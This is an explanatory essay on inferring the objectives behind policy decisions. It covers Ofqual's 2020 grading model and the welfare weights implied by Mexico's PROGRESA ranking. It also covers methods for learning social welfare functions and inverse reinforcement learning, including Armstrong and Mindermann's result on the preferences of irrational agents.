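Coyle writes that the aim of preventing grade inflation had not been public, and that statisticians might have warned about the consequences if it had been. But Ofqual's documents show that the aim was public. On 23 March, the education secretary told Parliament that the distribution of grades should follow a similar pattern to other years. He repeated this in his formal direction to Ofqual on 31 March.

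In April, Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) asked for views on five aims for the model, including giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved and protecting them from systematic disadvantage. It also asked how much weight a school's past results should have. In the trade press, FE Week's *Ofqual seeks views on plans for teachers to estimate GCSE and A-level* (2020) reported that final results would not necessarily match the schools' assessments.

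Replies to Ofqual's consultation included the warning that Coyle thought was missing. Ofqual counted 12,623 responses, plus 62 by email, in the decisions it published afterwards. Of those who answered the question about the aims, 89 per cent supported them. Support for emphasizing past results was weaker, with 54 per cent in favour and 33 per cent against. Some people objected that students who had excelled would suffer for the poor performance of earlier students at their school.

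Ofqual accepted that its model could not allow for individuals who would have done better than the statistics predicted, and said they could sit exams in the autumn. It still used the model because it thought relying more on teachers' grades would be less fair to students overall.

A weaker version of Coyle's claim still holds. The five aims were too imprecise to rank one set of grades above another, so they did not amount to an objective. Ofqual said the list was not in order of priority and the aims had to be balanced against each other. The list did not specify how many students could receive too low a grade for the sake of steady national results. Schools also had to keep their teachers' grades confidential until after results day, so students could not work out in advance how much the model would lower their grades.

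The case therefore only partly supports the idea that vague aims prevent conflict. The aims were vague and popular, but agreement on them did not last once students saw their grades. The 89 per cent figure may also have overstated public support, since it came from people who chose to respond.

Ofqual recognized that giving many students too low a grade would have far more serious consequences than being too generous, but it also wanted to protect the value of the qualifications. It could have been more precise by proposing a number for how much worse an undeserved low grade was than an undeserved high one. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) describes a tool developed by Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge that weights errors in this way. The tool counts releasing someone who goes on to reoffend violently as worse than detaining someone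 who would not have reoffended, so it makes about twice as many of the cautious errors as the dangerous ones.

With a similar number for exam grades, people could have argued in April about how to treat students at weak schools. Many would still have disliked the answer, but Ofqual would have had time to change the model.

### Boston's school start times

Parents fought the Boston plan for bus routes and school start times even though it met goals that the school district had published. A cheaper timetable may upset some families by giving them a start time they dislike. For example, one bus might serve three schools if they start at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30, whereas three schools that all start at 8.30 would need three buses. Making the timetable fairer also takes good start times away from families who already have them.

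Dimitris Bertsimas, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researcher who helped design the plan, later said, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." K-12 Dive reported that the district shelved the new start times but kept working with the MIT team to make its transport more efficient. This fits Coyle's point about shared interests. Most families can accept a cheaper bus route if their children still arrive on time, but many lose something when start times change.

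The Boston case is weak evidence that stating the goals caused the plan to fail. K-12 Dive also reported opposition to new start times in other communities, where parents worried about after-school activities, transport and meal times. Boston's parents might have objected as strongly if officials had drawn up the same timetable by hand.

Goodman's criticism of the consultation suggests that the district should have said more. Disruption also seems to have had little weight in the goals. If the district had limited how far any school's start time could move in one year, the plan would probably have saved less money, but fewer families would have had to rearrange their lives at the same time.

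### Who chooses when officials do not

Manley criticizes the belief that machine learning lets organizations avoid subjective policy decisions. She points out that developers often weight all errors equally without discussing it, which is also a policy decision. She recommends that agencies state and justify both the objective and the relative weight of different errors, even if the weights are equal.

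The loan scheme shows how a compromise could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. If the ministers gave a software supplier their criteria but no objective, the supplier would have to choose something to predict. It would probably choose repayment, because banks have years of repayment records, while the number of jobs a loan saved is a treatment effect, which no record shows directly. Repayment would then take priority over jobs, and the minister who cared about jobs would have had no say. If officials also treated the software as a routine purchase, the public might never hear about the choice.

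A defender of vagueness could reply that ministers should leave such decisions to caseworkers, who can apply an unclear policy with judgement and make exceptions. But caseworkers rank applicants too, and two of them may treat the same firm differently. Coyle observes that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of policy outcomes, so inconsistent decisions could continue unnoticed for years.

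Coyle is more persuasive about institutions that people distrust. Many law-abiding citizens do not believe that the police and courts act in their interests, and publishing an algorithm's objective will not persuade them. She argues that governments should first make the institutions trustworthy, though she accepts that more openness about objectives could eventually be good for democracy. But distrust is also a reason to publish objectives, because people who suspect an agency have little reason to accept an objective they cannot see.

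### Stating only what people agree on

Officials can preserve part of a compromise by stating a range. The ministers might agree that saving a job is worth between £500 and £2,000 of repayment, without agreeing on an exact figure. The software could then choose between two firms whenever the choice would be the same at every value in the range, and send the other cases to a panel.

The printer would save ten more jobs than the software firm and repay £2,000 less, so it ranks above the firm if a job is worth more than £200. The whole range is above £200, so the software can put the printer ahead. The order of the caterer and the software firm reverses at £1,000 per job, and the order of the caterer and the printer reverses at about £1,270. Both values are inside the range, so the panel would have to decide how each pair is ranked.

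The range would stop a supplier from ranking firms on repayment alone, since that would value a job at zero. The ministers could add constraints that both accept, such as reserving a third of the money for firms with fewer than 50 employees. They could also set a date to review the range, which would make compromise easier because any loss might be temporary.

A partial statement works best when the range is narrow or the cases are few. If the ministers could agree only that a job is worth between nothing and £10,000, the software would leave many more close decisions to the panel. A panel might manage a few hundred loans and could explain its decisions to the firms it rejected. It could not have graded the 718,276 A-level entries of 2020 before the university term began. Somebody has to choose the figure in advance for that many cases, and voters can at least remove a minister who chooses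 it in public.

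## Estimating the weights implied by an existing policy

Economists have inferred welfare weights from past decisions about public works, road routes, taxes and cash transfers.

### Weights behind past projects

Burton Weisbrod's conference paper *Income redistribution effects and benefit-cost analysis* (1968) tried to infer the weights from public projects that governments had already chosen. The Brookings Institution published it with comments by Haveman and Mack. *Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs* lists it among the early efforts to develop distributional weights, as welfare weights are usually called in benefit-cost analysis.

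Suppose a government must choose between two irrigation schemes that cost the same. One would bring benefits of £6 million to a poor region and £2 million to the rest of the country, and the other would bring £1 million and £9 million. The government picks the first, although its total is lower. If it is maximizing weighted benefits, with a weight of w on the poor region and 1 on the rest of the country, then 6w + 2 > w + 9, so w is above 1.4. Later the government turns down a scheme worth £5 million to the region and £1 million elsewhere in favour of one worth £2 million and £8 million. By the same reasoning, w is below about 2.3.

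A third decision might make sense only if w is below 1. No single weight would then fit all three, and the analyst would have to allow for mistakes or for aims the equation leaves out. Kaushik Basu later wrote a book on inferring governments' preferences, *Revealed Preference of Government* (1980).

In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) developed a method for studying agencies that choose among a few distinct options. McFadden (1976) applied it to the California Division of Highways' selection of freeway routes. He examined which form of benefit-cost calculation best described the agency's choices, how much weight it implicitly gave to indirect benefits and costs, and whether politics influenced its decisions. He claimed only that the agency behaved as if it followed the rule he estimated.

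Economists still use this approach to study Californian transport. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) studied the state's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. Support was higher in places that stood to gain more from the line. Fajgelbaum and colleagues compared the proposed network with alternative designs and inferred that the planners cared strongly about winning political support.

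### Weights behind a tax schedule

When a government sets income taxes, it decides how much people at each income keep. The inverse-optimum method starts from the existing tax schedule and finds the weights that would make it the best one available. Vidar Christiansen published early work on the method in 1977.

Giving £1 to people at a certain income rarely costs the government exactly £1, because they may change how much they work and so how much tax they pay. If F is the extra revenue the government loses for this reason, the full cost is 1 + F. On an optimal schedule, the government cannot do better by taking a little from one group and giving it to another, so the last pound it spends must buy the same weighted benefit everywhere. The weight on people with income y must therefore be proportional to the cost of reaching them:

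g(y) = 1 + F(y)

For example, giving £1 to low earners might cost the government £1.20 because some of them work less. A £1 tax cut for high earners might cost only 60p because they earn more and pay some of it back in tax. A government that is content with this schedule could give low earners £1 less, save £1.20, and use it to give high earners £2. Since it chooses not to, it must value a pound to a low earner at least twice as much as a pound to a high earner. If it would not move money in the other direction either, the ratio is exactly two.

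In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren applied the method to US tax returns from 2012. The tax schedule implied a weight on the poor roughly 1.5 to 2 times the weight on the rich.

The weights depend heavily on estimates of how people respond to taxes. If a tax cut for the rich would increase revenue, 1 + F is negative, and the schedule makes sense only if the government wants the rich to be worse off. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro (2012) found that French taxes implied a negative weight on the richest taxpayers under some plausible assumptions about their behaviour. It is at least as likely that French officials expected the rich to respond differently.

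Björkegren and colleagues point out that this work deals with policies that depend on one characteristic, income, and affect one outcome, consumption. They wanted a method for policies that rank people on many characteristics and affect several outcomes.

### How PROGRESA ranked households

The test case was PROGRESA, which Mexico's federal government launched in 1997. It paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they took their children to the doctor or sent them to school. About 99 per cent of enrolled households met the conditions. Policy documents emphasized reducing poverty and improving poor children's health and education, but these aims do not determine how many fewer sick days are worth as much as a given rise in consumption.

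Within each poor village, the programme ranked households by a poverty score. Its designers first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then used discriminant analysis, a statistical technique, to predict that classification from characteristics such as household make-up, housing materials, and whether members spoke an indigenous language. Finally, officials presented the list of eligible households at village meetings, which led to a few changes.

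The score was thus a prediction of poverty, so nobody needed to decide how much an indigenous family's wellbeing should count or estimate how much any family would gain from the money.

Researchers can estimate those gains because the government randomly chose which villages would join PROGRESA first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used surveys from October 1998 and November 1999, and focused on 7,767 households with at least one child aged five or under and one aged six to 16, because they needed children in both age groups to measure all their outcomes. These households received nearly identical payments, so the researchers could treat them as equally costly to help.

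### The model

The model says how much social welfare rises if household i gets the grant:

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δv₁ᵢ + b₂Δv₂ᵢ + b₃Δv₃ᵢ + a)

Each Δv is a treatment effect. The first is the effect on the logarithm of consumption per person, so a given percentage rise counts the same for everyone. The others are on sick days per young child and missed school days per older child. Each b is the outcome weight on the corresponding effect. The base value a is the value, under the policy, of giving a household the grant regardless of any measured effect.

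The welfare weight w multiplies everything in the brackets. It depends on x, which contains the household's income and size, and the age, education and indigenous status of its head. Each characteristic multiplies the weight by a constant factor, and Björkegren and colleagues report the logarithm of that factor as its coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means the characteristic doesn't affect the weight, and −0.174 means it multiplies the weight by about 0.84.

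Doubling every ΔS leaves the order unchanged, so the researchers cannot infer the overall scale of the weights from a ranking. They therefore fix the base value at 1 and measure the outcome weights relative to it.

### From gains to weights

The estimation has two steps. The analyst first uses the experiment to predict how much each household would gain. Björkegren and colleagues did this with ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting an equation to data, and let the effect of the grant vary with household characteristics. They fitted the equation on 6,784 potentially eligible households and used it to predict gains for the other households in the ranking too.

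On average, the grant raised consumption per person by about 16 per cent and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child. It made almost no difference to missed school days. Some households gained much more than others, and indigenous households had particularly large increases in consumption.

In the second step, the analyst looks for the weights that best explain the ranking, given those predicted gains. The model builds the ranking from the top, as if the policy repeatedly picked the next household from everyone still waiting. The probability that it picks household i is

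P(i) = exp(ΔSᵢ) / Σ exp(ΔSₖ)

where the sum covers i and every household below it. Households with larger ΔS are more likely to come first, but the model allows for errors, so one odd placement does not rule out a set of weights. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole ranking.

Suppose a programme ranked three households in the order A, B, C. One set of weights gives them ΔS values of 2, 1 and 0. A then has about a 67 per cent chance of coming first, and B has about a 73 per cent chance of coming before C, so the likelihood of the full ranking is 0.49. Another set gives values of 0, 1 and 2, and the likelihood falls to 0.02. A computer tries many sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest likelihood.

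To see how uncertain the results were, the researchers repeated both steps many times, each time randomly giving some households more influence and others less. Their intervals therefore include uncertainty about who gained as well as about the weights.

### The exclusion restriction

A critic could explain any ranking much more simply by saying that the policy favours whoever is at the top. In the model, this means setting all the outcome weights to zero, so that gains do not matter, and letting the welfare weight depend on every characteristic that predicts gains. Favouritism would then explain the ranking as well as any mixture of favouritism and concern for gains, and more data would not help to decide between them.

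Björkegren and colleagues avoid this with an exclusion restriction, which allows some characteristics to affect how much a household gains but not its welfare weight. They chose detailed measures of age and sex, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or men aged 55 and over. These measures help predict the grant's effects, and the researchers thought the policy was unlikely to value a child differently because of them.

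Two families can have the same income and size, and heads of the same age, education and indigenous status, even if one includes a grandfather and the other a young aunt. Under the restriction, both families have the same welfare weight. If the experiment suggests that the aunt's family would gain more consumption and PROGRESA ranks it higher, this is evidence in the model that the ranking rewards consumption gains. The analyst can use many such pairs to determine the outcome weights, then find the welfare weights by comparing households with similar weighted gains but different characteristics.

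The restriction could easily fail because the poverty score included household composition. The aunt's family might have scored higher because similar families tended to be poor. If those families also tended to gain more consumption, a response to poverty would appear in the model as a value placed on consumption. Björkegren and colleagues describe this danger with the example of a policymaker who cares about "neediness" that the listed characteristics do not capture.

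An analyst who does not trust the restriction can fix some of the weights and estimate the others. For instance, the analyst could use medical research to set the value of preventing a sick day, then estimate which welfare weights fit the ranking. Any error in the assumed values would carry over into the estimates.

If a programme discriminates by race but the analyst leaves race out of the model, the model may attribute the difference in treatment to income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including both the characteristics people think should count and those they suspect of causing bias.

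### Indigenous households

The table compares the priority that PROGRESA gave to different households with the welfare weights that the 2025 version of the study infers. All the figures are logarithms. The priority column comes from the same ranking model without the treatment effects.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | 95% interval for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
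| Indigenous head | 0.606 | −0.174 | −0.225 to −0.042 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.234 to −0.138 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.082 to 0.118 |
| Each extra year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.021 to −0.010 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.944 to −0.502 |

For most characteristics, the two columns are close. PROGRESA gave priority to poorer and larger households with less educated heads, and their implied weights are also higher. A household with twice the income of another has a weight about 12 per cent lower. Measuring consumption in logarithms already makes an extra peso count for more in a poorer household, so this figure is not comparable with the Green Book's elasticity of 1.3.

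Indigenous households are the exception, because PROGRESA ranked them well above other households with the same characteristics (by 0.606 in logarithms), but their implied weight is about 16 per cent lower. Larger gains from the grant can explain this. For example, if the grant would raise log consumption by 0.24 in an indigenous household and 0.09 in another, the unweighted gains are about 2.46 and 1.55, using the estimated outcome weight of 6.07 on consumption and a base value of 1. Multiplying the indigenous household's gain by 0.84 reduces it to 2.06, so that household still ranks first.

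If the policy had weighted all households equally and valued outcomes as the model estimates, it would have given indigenous households much more priority than it did (1.987 instead of 0.606). Their implied weight is therefore negative, even though the ranking favoured them. VoxDev argues that critics who accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism would have an incomplete view.

But the negative weight depends on how highly the policy is assumed to value consumption. If consumption counts for less, the larger gains of indigenous households explain less of their priority, so their welfare weight must be higher to account for the rest. When Björkegren and colleagues left consumption out, the implied weights were close to the raw ranking. When they fixed the outcome weights to make consumption much less important, indigenous households had a positive weight.

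The sign also changed in two other checks. Measuring consumption in pesos instead of logarithms gave indigenous households a positive weight, though it was much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. Using only the list of who was eligible, not the full ranking, also gave them a positive weight, but it was barely distinguishable from zero. Replacing ordinary least squares with a more flexible method, or correcting for errors in the predicted gains, made little difference.

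The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that gains explain much of the priority than for the claim that the policy disfavoured indigenous households. Officials who misjudged the gains could still have meant to favour indigenous households.

### Consumption and paternalism

The researchers also asked whether the ranking was consistent with letting families make their own choices. They call a policy paternalistic if it values an outcome differently from the household that chooses it.

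If a mother has divided her money between food and savings well by her own standards, shifting ten pesos from one to the other leaves her about equally well off. A policy based on her values should therefore count the grant's benefit to her budget, which the base value captures, and put no extra weight on what she buys. In a model of outcomes that families choose, a nonzero outcome weight suggests that the policy reflects different values from theirs.

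The estimated weight on log consumption was 6.07, with an interval from 4.04 to 7.19. On this reading, PROGRESA's ranking implied a higher value on consumption than families placed on it. VoxDev suggests that designers may have favoured households that would spend the grant instead of saving it because they worried that parents spent too little on children. This explanation is speculative, given how the designers built the score. The ranking could also reflect the confusion between poverty and consumption gains described above.

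About 55 per cent of the grant's average value in the model came from the base value and 45 per cent from consumption. Health and schooling together contributed less than 1 per cent, although they were among the programme's official aims. Schooling contributed little because the grant hardly changed attendance, even though one fewer missed school day per child carries about as much weight as an 8 per cent rise in consumption.

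These smaller outcome weights are very uncertain. For a sick day, the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.56, so the policy and families may have agreed. According to the paper's text, the schooling interval also includes zero, but the results table gives −1.33 to −0.03, which narrowly excludes it.

Formal tests rejected the hypotheses of equal welfare weights and of no paternalism, each with a p-value below one in a trillion. A p-value is the probability of getting estimates at least this extreme if the hypothesis were true. These p-values account for chance variation in the data, but they are valid only if the model and its exclusion restriction are right.

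### What Mexican residents said they wanted

To compare the implied weights with people's opinions, the researchers surveyed 429 residents of Mexico in 2023. They used price lists, in which respondents choose repeatedly between two options as the amount of money in one of them rises.

For example, respondents to an earlier survey could give 600 pesos per person to one household or between 75 and 2,700 pesos to another (the study's 2022 draft reproduces the questionnaire). Someone who switched to the second household when its amount reached 450 pesos valued a peso to that household about 1.33 times as much as a peso to the first. Respondents also judged whether a household would be better off with one fewer day of child illness or with money.

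In 2023 the median responses gave indigenous households about 7 per cent more weight (0.065 in logarithms), whereas the ranking implied a negative weight. Residents also valued children's health more than they expected parents to, and more than the ranking implied. Their answers to separate questions were consistent with support for some paternalism.

Björkegren and colleagues describe the other welfare weights as similar to the residents' preferences, but they are similar mostly in direction. If the head of a household finished middle school, the household's weight falls by 0.727 in the ranking but by only 0.065 in the survey. Residents' preference for poorer households was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey also took place more than 20 years after the government drew up the ranking, so it cannot show what Mexicans wanted in 1999.

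### Other rankings PROGRESA could have used

The researchers then reversed the method. They chose a set of weights, ranked households by the resulting ΔS, and predicted what would have happened if PROGRESA had helped the same number of households from the top of that ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Priority for indigenous households (log) | Priority for higher income (log) | Consumption, compared with actual | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
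|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual poverty score | 0.606 | −0.237 | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' preferences | 2.289 | −0.344 | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Consumption gains only | 2.372 | −0.375 | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Schooling gains only | −0.114 | 0.303 | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Health gains only | −0.023 | 0.178 | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

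Each of the last three rankings keeps the estimated welfare weights but counts only one kind of outcome. A policymaker who cared only about attendance would put richer and smaller households first, because the grant would do more for their children's attendance. Children would miss about 14 per cent fewer school days than under the actual ranking, but consumption would be slightly lower. An agency that announced an education programme for the poor might not expect its objective to put richer households first.

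Residents gave indigenous households only a little extra weight, but following the residents' preferences would have greatly raised those households' priority, mostly because of the size of their gains from treatment. A modest change in stated values can therefore lead to a very different list of recipients if the agency also starts to account for treatment effects.

The average outcomes change much less than the rankings do. According to VoxDev, consumption under the actual policy and the residents' preferred policy would differ by only 1.4 per cent, and sick days by about 0.01 per child. But the choice of ranking would determine whether families near the cut-off got the grant.

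Nobody has tried these alternative rankings, and the real improvements could be smaller than predicted. The researchers used the same estimated gains to build the rankings and to predict their effects, so households whose gains they overestimated are more likely to appear near the top. There is also evidence that families in the programme shared money with neighbours outside it. If some families shared more than others, a ranking based only on recipients' own gains would miss part of the benefit.

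The method can also compare rankings that a government has used. In 2003 Mexico expanded the programme and adopted a new poverty score. The implied weight on indigenous households rose to 0.062, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.196, and the preference for poorer households weakened. Björkegren and colleagues calculated this from the gains measured in the original experiment, so the comparison assumes that families would still benefit in the same way.

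### Changes between the 2022 draft and the 2025 version

An earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), instead based its main estimates on gains predicted with causal forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits households into groups that respond differently to the grant. It covered 6,642 ranked households, compared with 7,767 in the later version, and used a 2021 survey of 315 residents. The table shows the weights in both versions as percentages.

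| Implied or stated welfare weight | 2022 draft | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous households, 1999 ranking | 12% lower | 16% lower |
| Each 1% of extra income | 0.14% lower | 0.19% lower |
| Each extra household member | 6% higher | 11% higher |
| More educated head | 33% lower (high school) | 52% lower (middle school) |
| Indigenous households, 2003 ranking | 2% higher, could be zero | 6% higher |
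| Indigenous households, surveyed residents | 6% lower, could be zero | 7% higher |

Both versions imply that the 1999 ranking favoured poorer and larger households and gave less weight to indigenous ones. Because the versions share most of their data, their agreement is weaker support than an independent replication, but it suggests that the results do not depend on one way of predicting gains. The education estimate was less precise in the draft because only about 0.5 per cent of household heads had finished high school. Using middle school as the threshold gave a more precise estimate.

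The estimated value of giving the grant regardless of its effects fell from 179 pesos of consumption per person per month in the 2022 draft to 23 pesos in 2025. The 2022 estimate was more than five times the average transfer of about 34 pesos, but it had a very large margin of error. The draft suggested that the policy might value a peso of consumption less than a peso of transfer, but the 2025 estimate does not support this.

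The prediction for a policy based only on health also reversed. In the draft, such a policy would have given indigenous households slightly more priority than the actual ranking did. In the later table of results, it would have given them almost none, although the text still says that their priority would largely remain. In both versions, a policy based only on schooling would favour richer households, and one based only on consumption would put indigenous households much further up the list.

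The comparison with public opinion changed most. In the 2021 survey, residents gave indigenous households a slightly lower weight, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and from the weight implied by the ranking. An official who read the draft could have concluded that PROGRESA's treatment of indigenous households matched what the public wanted. In the 2023 survey, residents favoured indigenous households, and VoxDev now presents this as a mismatch that the government could correct.

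## Learning an objective from past decisions, and what the decisions cannot show

Björkegren and colleagues could estimate the weights behind PROGRESA because Mexico had run a randomized experiment and fully ranked households. Most agencies have only a file of past decisions. Computer scientists have proved that an analyst cannot learn some things from such a file, however long it is.

### Learning a social welfare function

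*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover a policymaker's social welfare function from examples. It assumes the policymaker ranks options by a power mean, a formula in which a single number, p, sets how much priority the worst off get. The formula can also give each person a weight. The paper's motivating example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health officials made thousands of decisions about schools, restaurants and gyms. Closing schools protected medically vulnerable people but hurt many students and parents. If officials were roughly maximizing some social welfare function, an analyst could try to infer it from their decisions.

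The analyst needs a list of options and a number for how much each person would benefit from each one. The policymaker then either scores each option's overall welfare or picks the better option from each pair. Past decisions usually supply only choices, because officials rarely score the options they turn down.

Even a few choices can narrow the range of possible values for p. In the earlier example, three plans gave two people wellbeing of 2 and 18, 5 and 13, and 6 and 9. An official who weights both people equally and picks the second plan over the first must have a p below about 0.67. If she also picks the second over the third, her p must be above about −1.04. These choices rule out the plain sum, where p is 1, and the rule of considering only the worst-off person.

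If the analyst does not know people's weights either, a computer has to search for both p and the weights. Pardeshi and colleagues tried 71 values of p between −3.5 and 3.5. For each value, the computer started from several guesses at the weights and adjusted them step by step to reduce the errors in predicting the policymaker's judgements. It then kept the combination with the smallest error. The search could in theory miss the best combination, but it worked well in their simulations.

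The table shows how the number of examples needed grows with d, the number of people the decisions affect, if the policymaker makes no mistakes.

| What the policymaker provides | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Does not grow with d | d log d |
| Choices between pairs | log d | d log d |

If the number of people, d, rises from 18 to 1,800, log d grows about 2.6-fold and d log d about 260-fold. The faster growth applies when the weights are unknown, because each extra person adds another weight to estimate. Pardeshi and colleagues warn that running their search for a whole country could require too much computation. An agency could reduce the work by giving one weight to each group, such as students or people over 70, but it would have to choose the groups.

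Scores are more informative than choices because the power mean of any set of benefits never falls as p rises, so a score helps identify p. The preferred option, however, can switch back and forth as p rises. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six people in which two options swap places five times.

Mistakes also increase the number of choices needed. If the policymaker picks the wrong option at random with probability ρ, that number is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)². An error rate of 10 per cent requires about 1.6 times as many choices, 25 per cent requires four times as many, and 40 per cent requires 25 times as many. At 50 per cent, the choices carry no information. Pardeshi and colleagues also analysed a more realistic case, in which mistakes are more likely when two options are almost equally good.

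Both cases assume that mistakes are random. If an official always underestimates the harm to one group, more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

### Tests on simulated policymakers

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American nonprofit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 people, including donors, volunteers, recipients and staff, valued hundreds of organizations that might receive a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues took those values as given and simulated a policymaker by fixing a p and a set of weights, calculating the welfare of each option, and adding random errors. They then checked whether the method could recover p and the weights.

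When the simulated policymaker gave scores, the learned function predicted them about as well as the true one did. The estimates of p and the weights improved with more examples and fewer errors. When the policymaker made choices using a p of −1.62, the estimates of p varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues think this is because changing p affects predictions less when p is negative. An analyst may therefore be able to predict an official's choices well without knowing how much priority she gives the worst off.

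In further tests, the people were also simulated, and errors left only about 71 per cent of their choices correct on average. The method still identified the truly better option more than 93 per cent of the time on average when the weights were known, but when they were unknown it became less accurate as the number of people grew.

These tests show that the method can recover a power mean from judgements that follow one, but none of the judgements came from real officials, so the tests cannot show that real officials use one. If an official serves people in the order they applied, or refuses to break a promise to one group, there may be no power mean that describes those decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues argue that restricting the search to power means reduces the risk of imitating a policymaker wrongly, since these functions satisfy reasonable axioms, but this helps only if the policymaker's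 own reasoning satisfies those axioms.

The method also treats people's benefits as known. If officials believed those benefits were different, the inferred weights can misrepresent their values, as in the earlier example of the rural and urban households. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of benefits are imperfect and leave the problem to future research.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

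Some decisions make sense only when you consider what might happen next. A housing officer may leave a flat empty today because she expects a more urgent case next week. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring the goals behind such decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and a computer learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

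An analyst studying the housing officer would first list the situations she can face, the actions open to her, and how likely each action is to lead to each later situation. He would then record what she does in each situation and look for rewards under which her actions earn at least as much in total as any alternative.

Suppose the officer can give her last flat to someone in moderate need or hold it for a week. There is a 60 per cent chance that someone in severe need will apply during the week, and if nobody does, another district takes the flat. If she holds it, 0.6 times the reward for housing a severe case must be at least as large as the reward for housing a moderate one, so she values housing the severe case at least 1.67 times as much.

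Many other rewards fit this decision. She might value severe cases twice or a hundred times as much as other cases, or she might prefer to keep flats empty. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, points out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

Ng and Russell described all the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, then looked for ways to choose among them. Early methods picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero, but the rule is a convention, and the officer's real reward may be different.

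Watching the officer in more situations narrows the range of rewards that could explain her decisions. If she still holds the flat when the chance of a severe case falls to 40 per cent, she must value that case at least 2.5 times as much. If she gives the flat away at 30 per cent, the ratio is at most about 3.3, and a preference for empty flats alone no longer explains her behaviour. The overall scale of the rewards stays unknown, as with PROGRESA's weights, but this is harmless.

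### Separating goals from errors

The calculation assumes that the officer knows the chances and acts on them sensibly, but people forget things, misjudge probabilities and give in to habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without an assumption about how rational someone is, any behaviour is compatible with any goal.

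An analyst can describe an officer using a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all her skills and biases. The analyst sees only the actions, so any goal can be made to fit them by assuming a planner that would turn that goal into the same actions.

The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to an officer who always houses families before single people. The last three rows correspond to what they call degenerate explanations.

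| What the officer wants | How she turns it into decisions |
|---|---|
| To help the people who will gain most | She judges the gains fairly well, with some bias |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| To take exactly the actions she takes | She always picks the action she values most at that moment |
| To avoid exactly the actions she takes | She always picks the action she values least at that moment |

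If the details of her bias match her behaviour, all four rows predict the same decisions in every situation, so even a perfect record of what she would do could not show which row is correct. The same decisions also fit a reversed version of the first row, in which she wants to help the people who will gain least but consistently does the opposite of what would achieve that.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Every explanation has to reproduce the officer's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The programs for the three degenerate explanations are barely longer than that. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because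 it must specify how she errs and by how much, and human errors can vary with context. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror image of a sensible explanation is about as simple as the original, so preferring simplicity does not rule it out either.

The claim about simplicity is weaker than the claim that any goal fits any behaviour. It depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without a proof, that sensible explanations are complex. But an analyst relying on simplicity would have to show that it favours the sensible explanation, and nobody has found a simple formula for human rationality.

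People judge each other's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. A manager makes a normative assumption when she treats an officer's morning decisions as a guide to the officer's values, but treats decisions at the end of a long shift as mistakes.

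### How far assumptions help

The most common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but make random errors. The PROGRESA study used a version of it to explain the order of households, and Pardeshi and colleagues used another in which errors are more likely when the options are close. The assumption makes an otherwise impossible problem solvable by computer, but it treats every systematic bias as a preference.

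Some researchers model particular biases instead. Evans and co-authors, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, estimate people's preferences together with their tendency to plan only a short way ahead or to overvalue immediate rewards. This can work if the analyst has correctly guessed which biases matter.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before an analyst draws faulty conclusions about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examined whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. It assumes that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so an analyst needs to know how much inaccuracy the method can tolerate.

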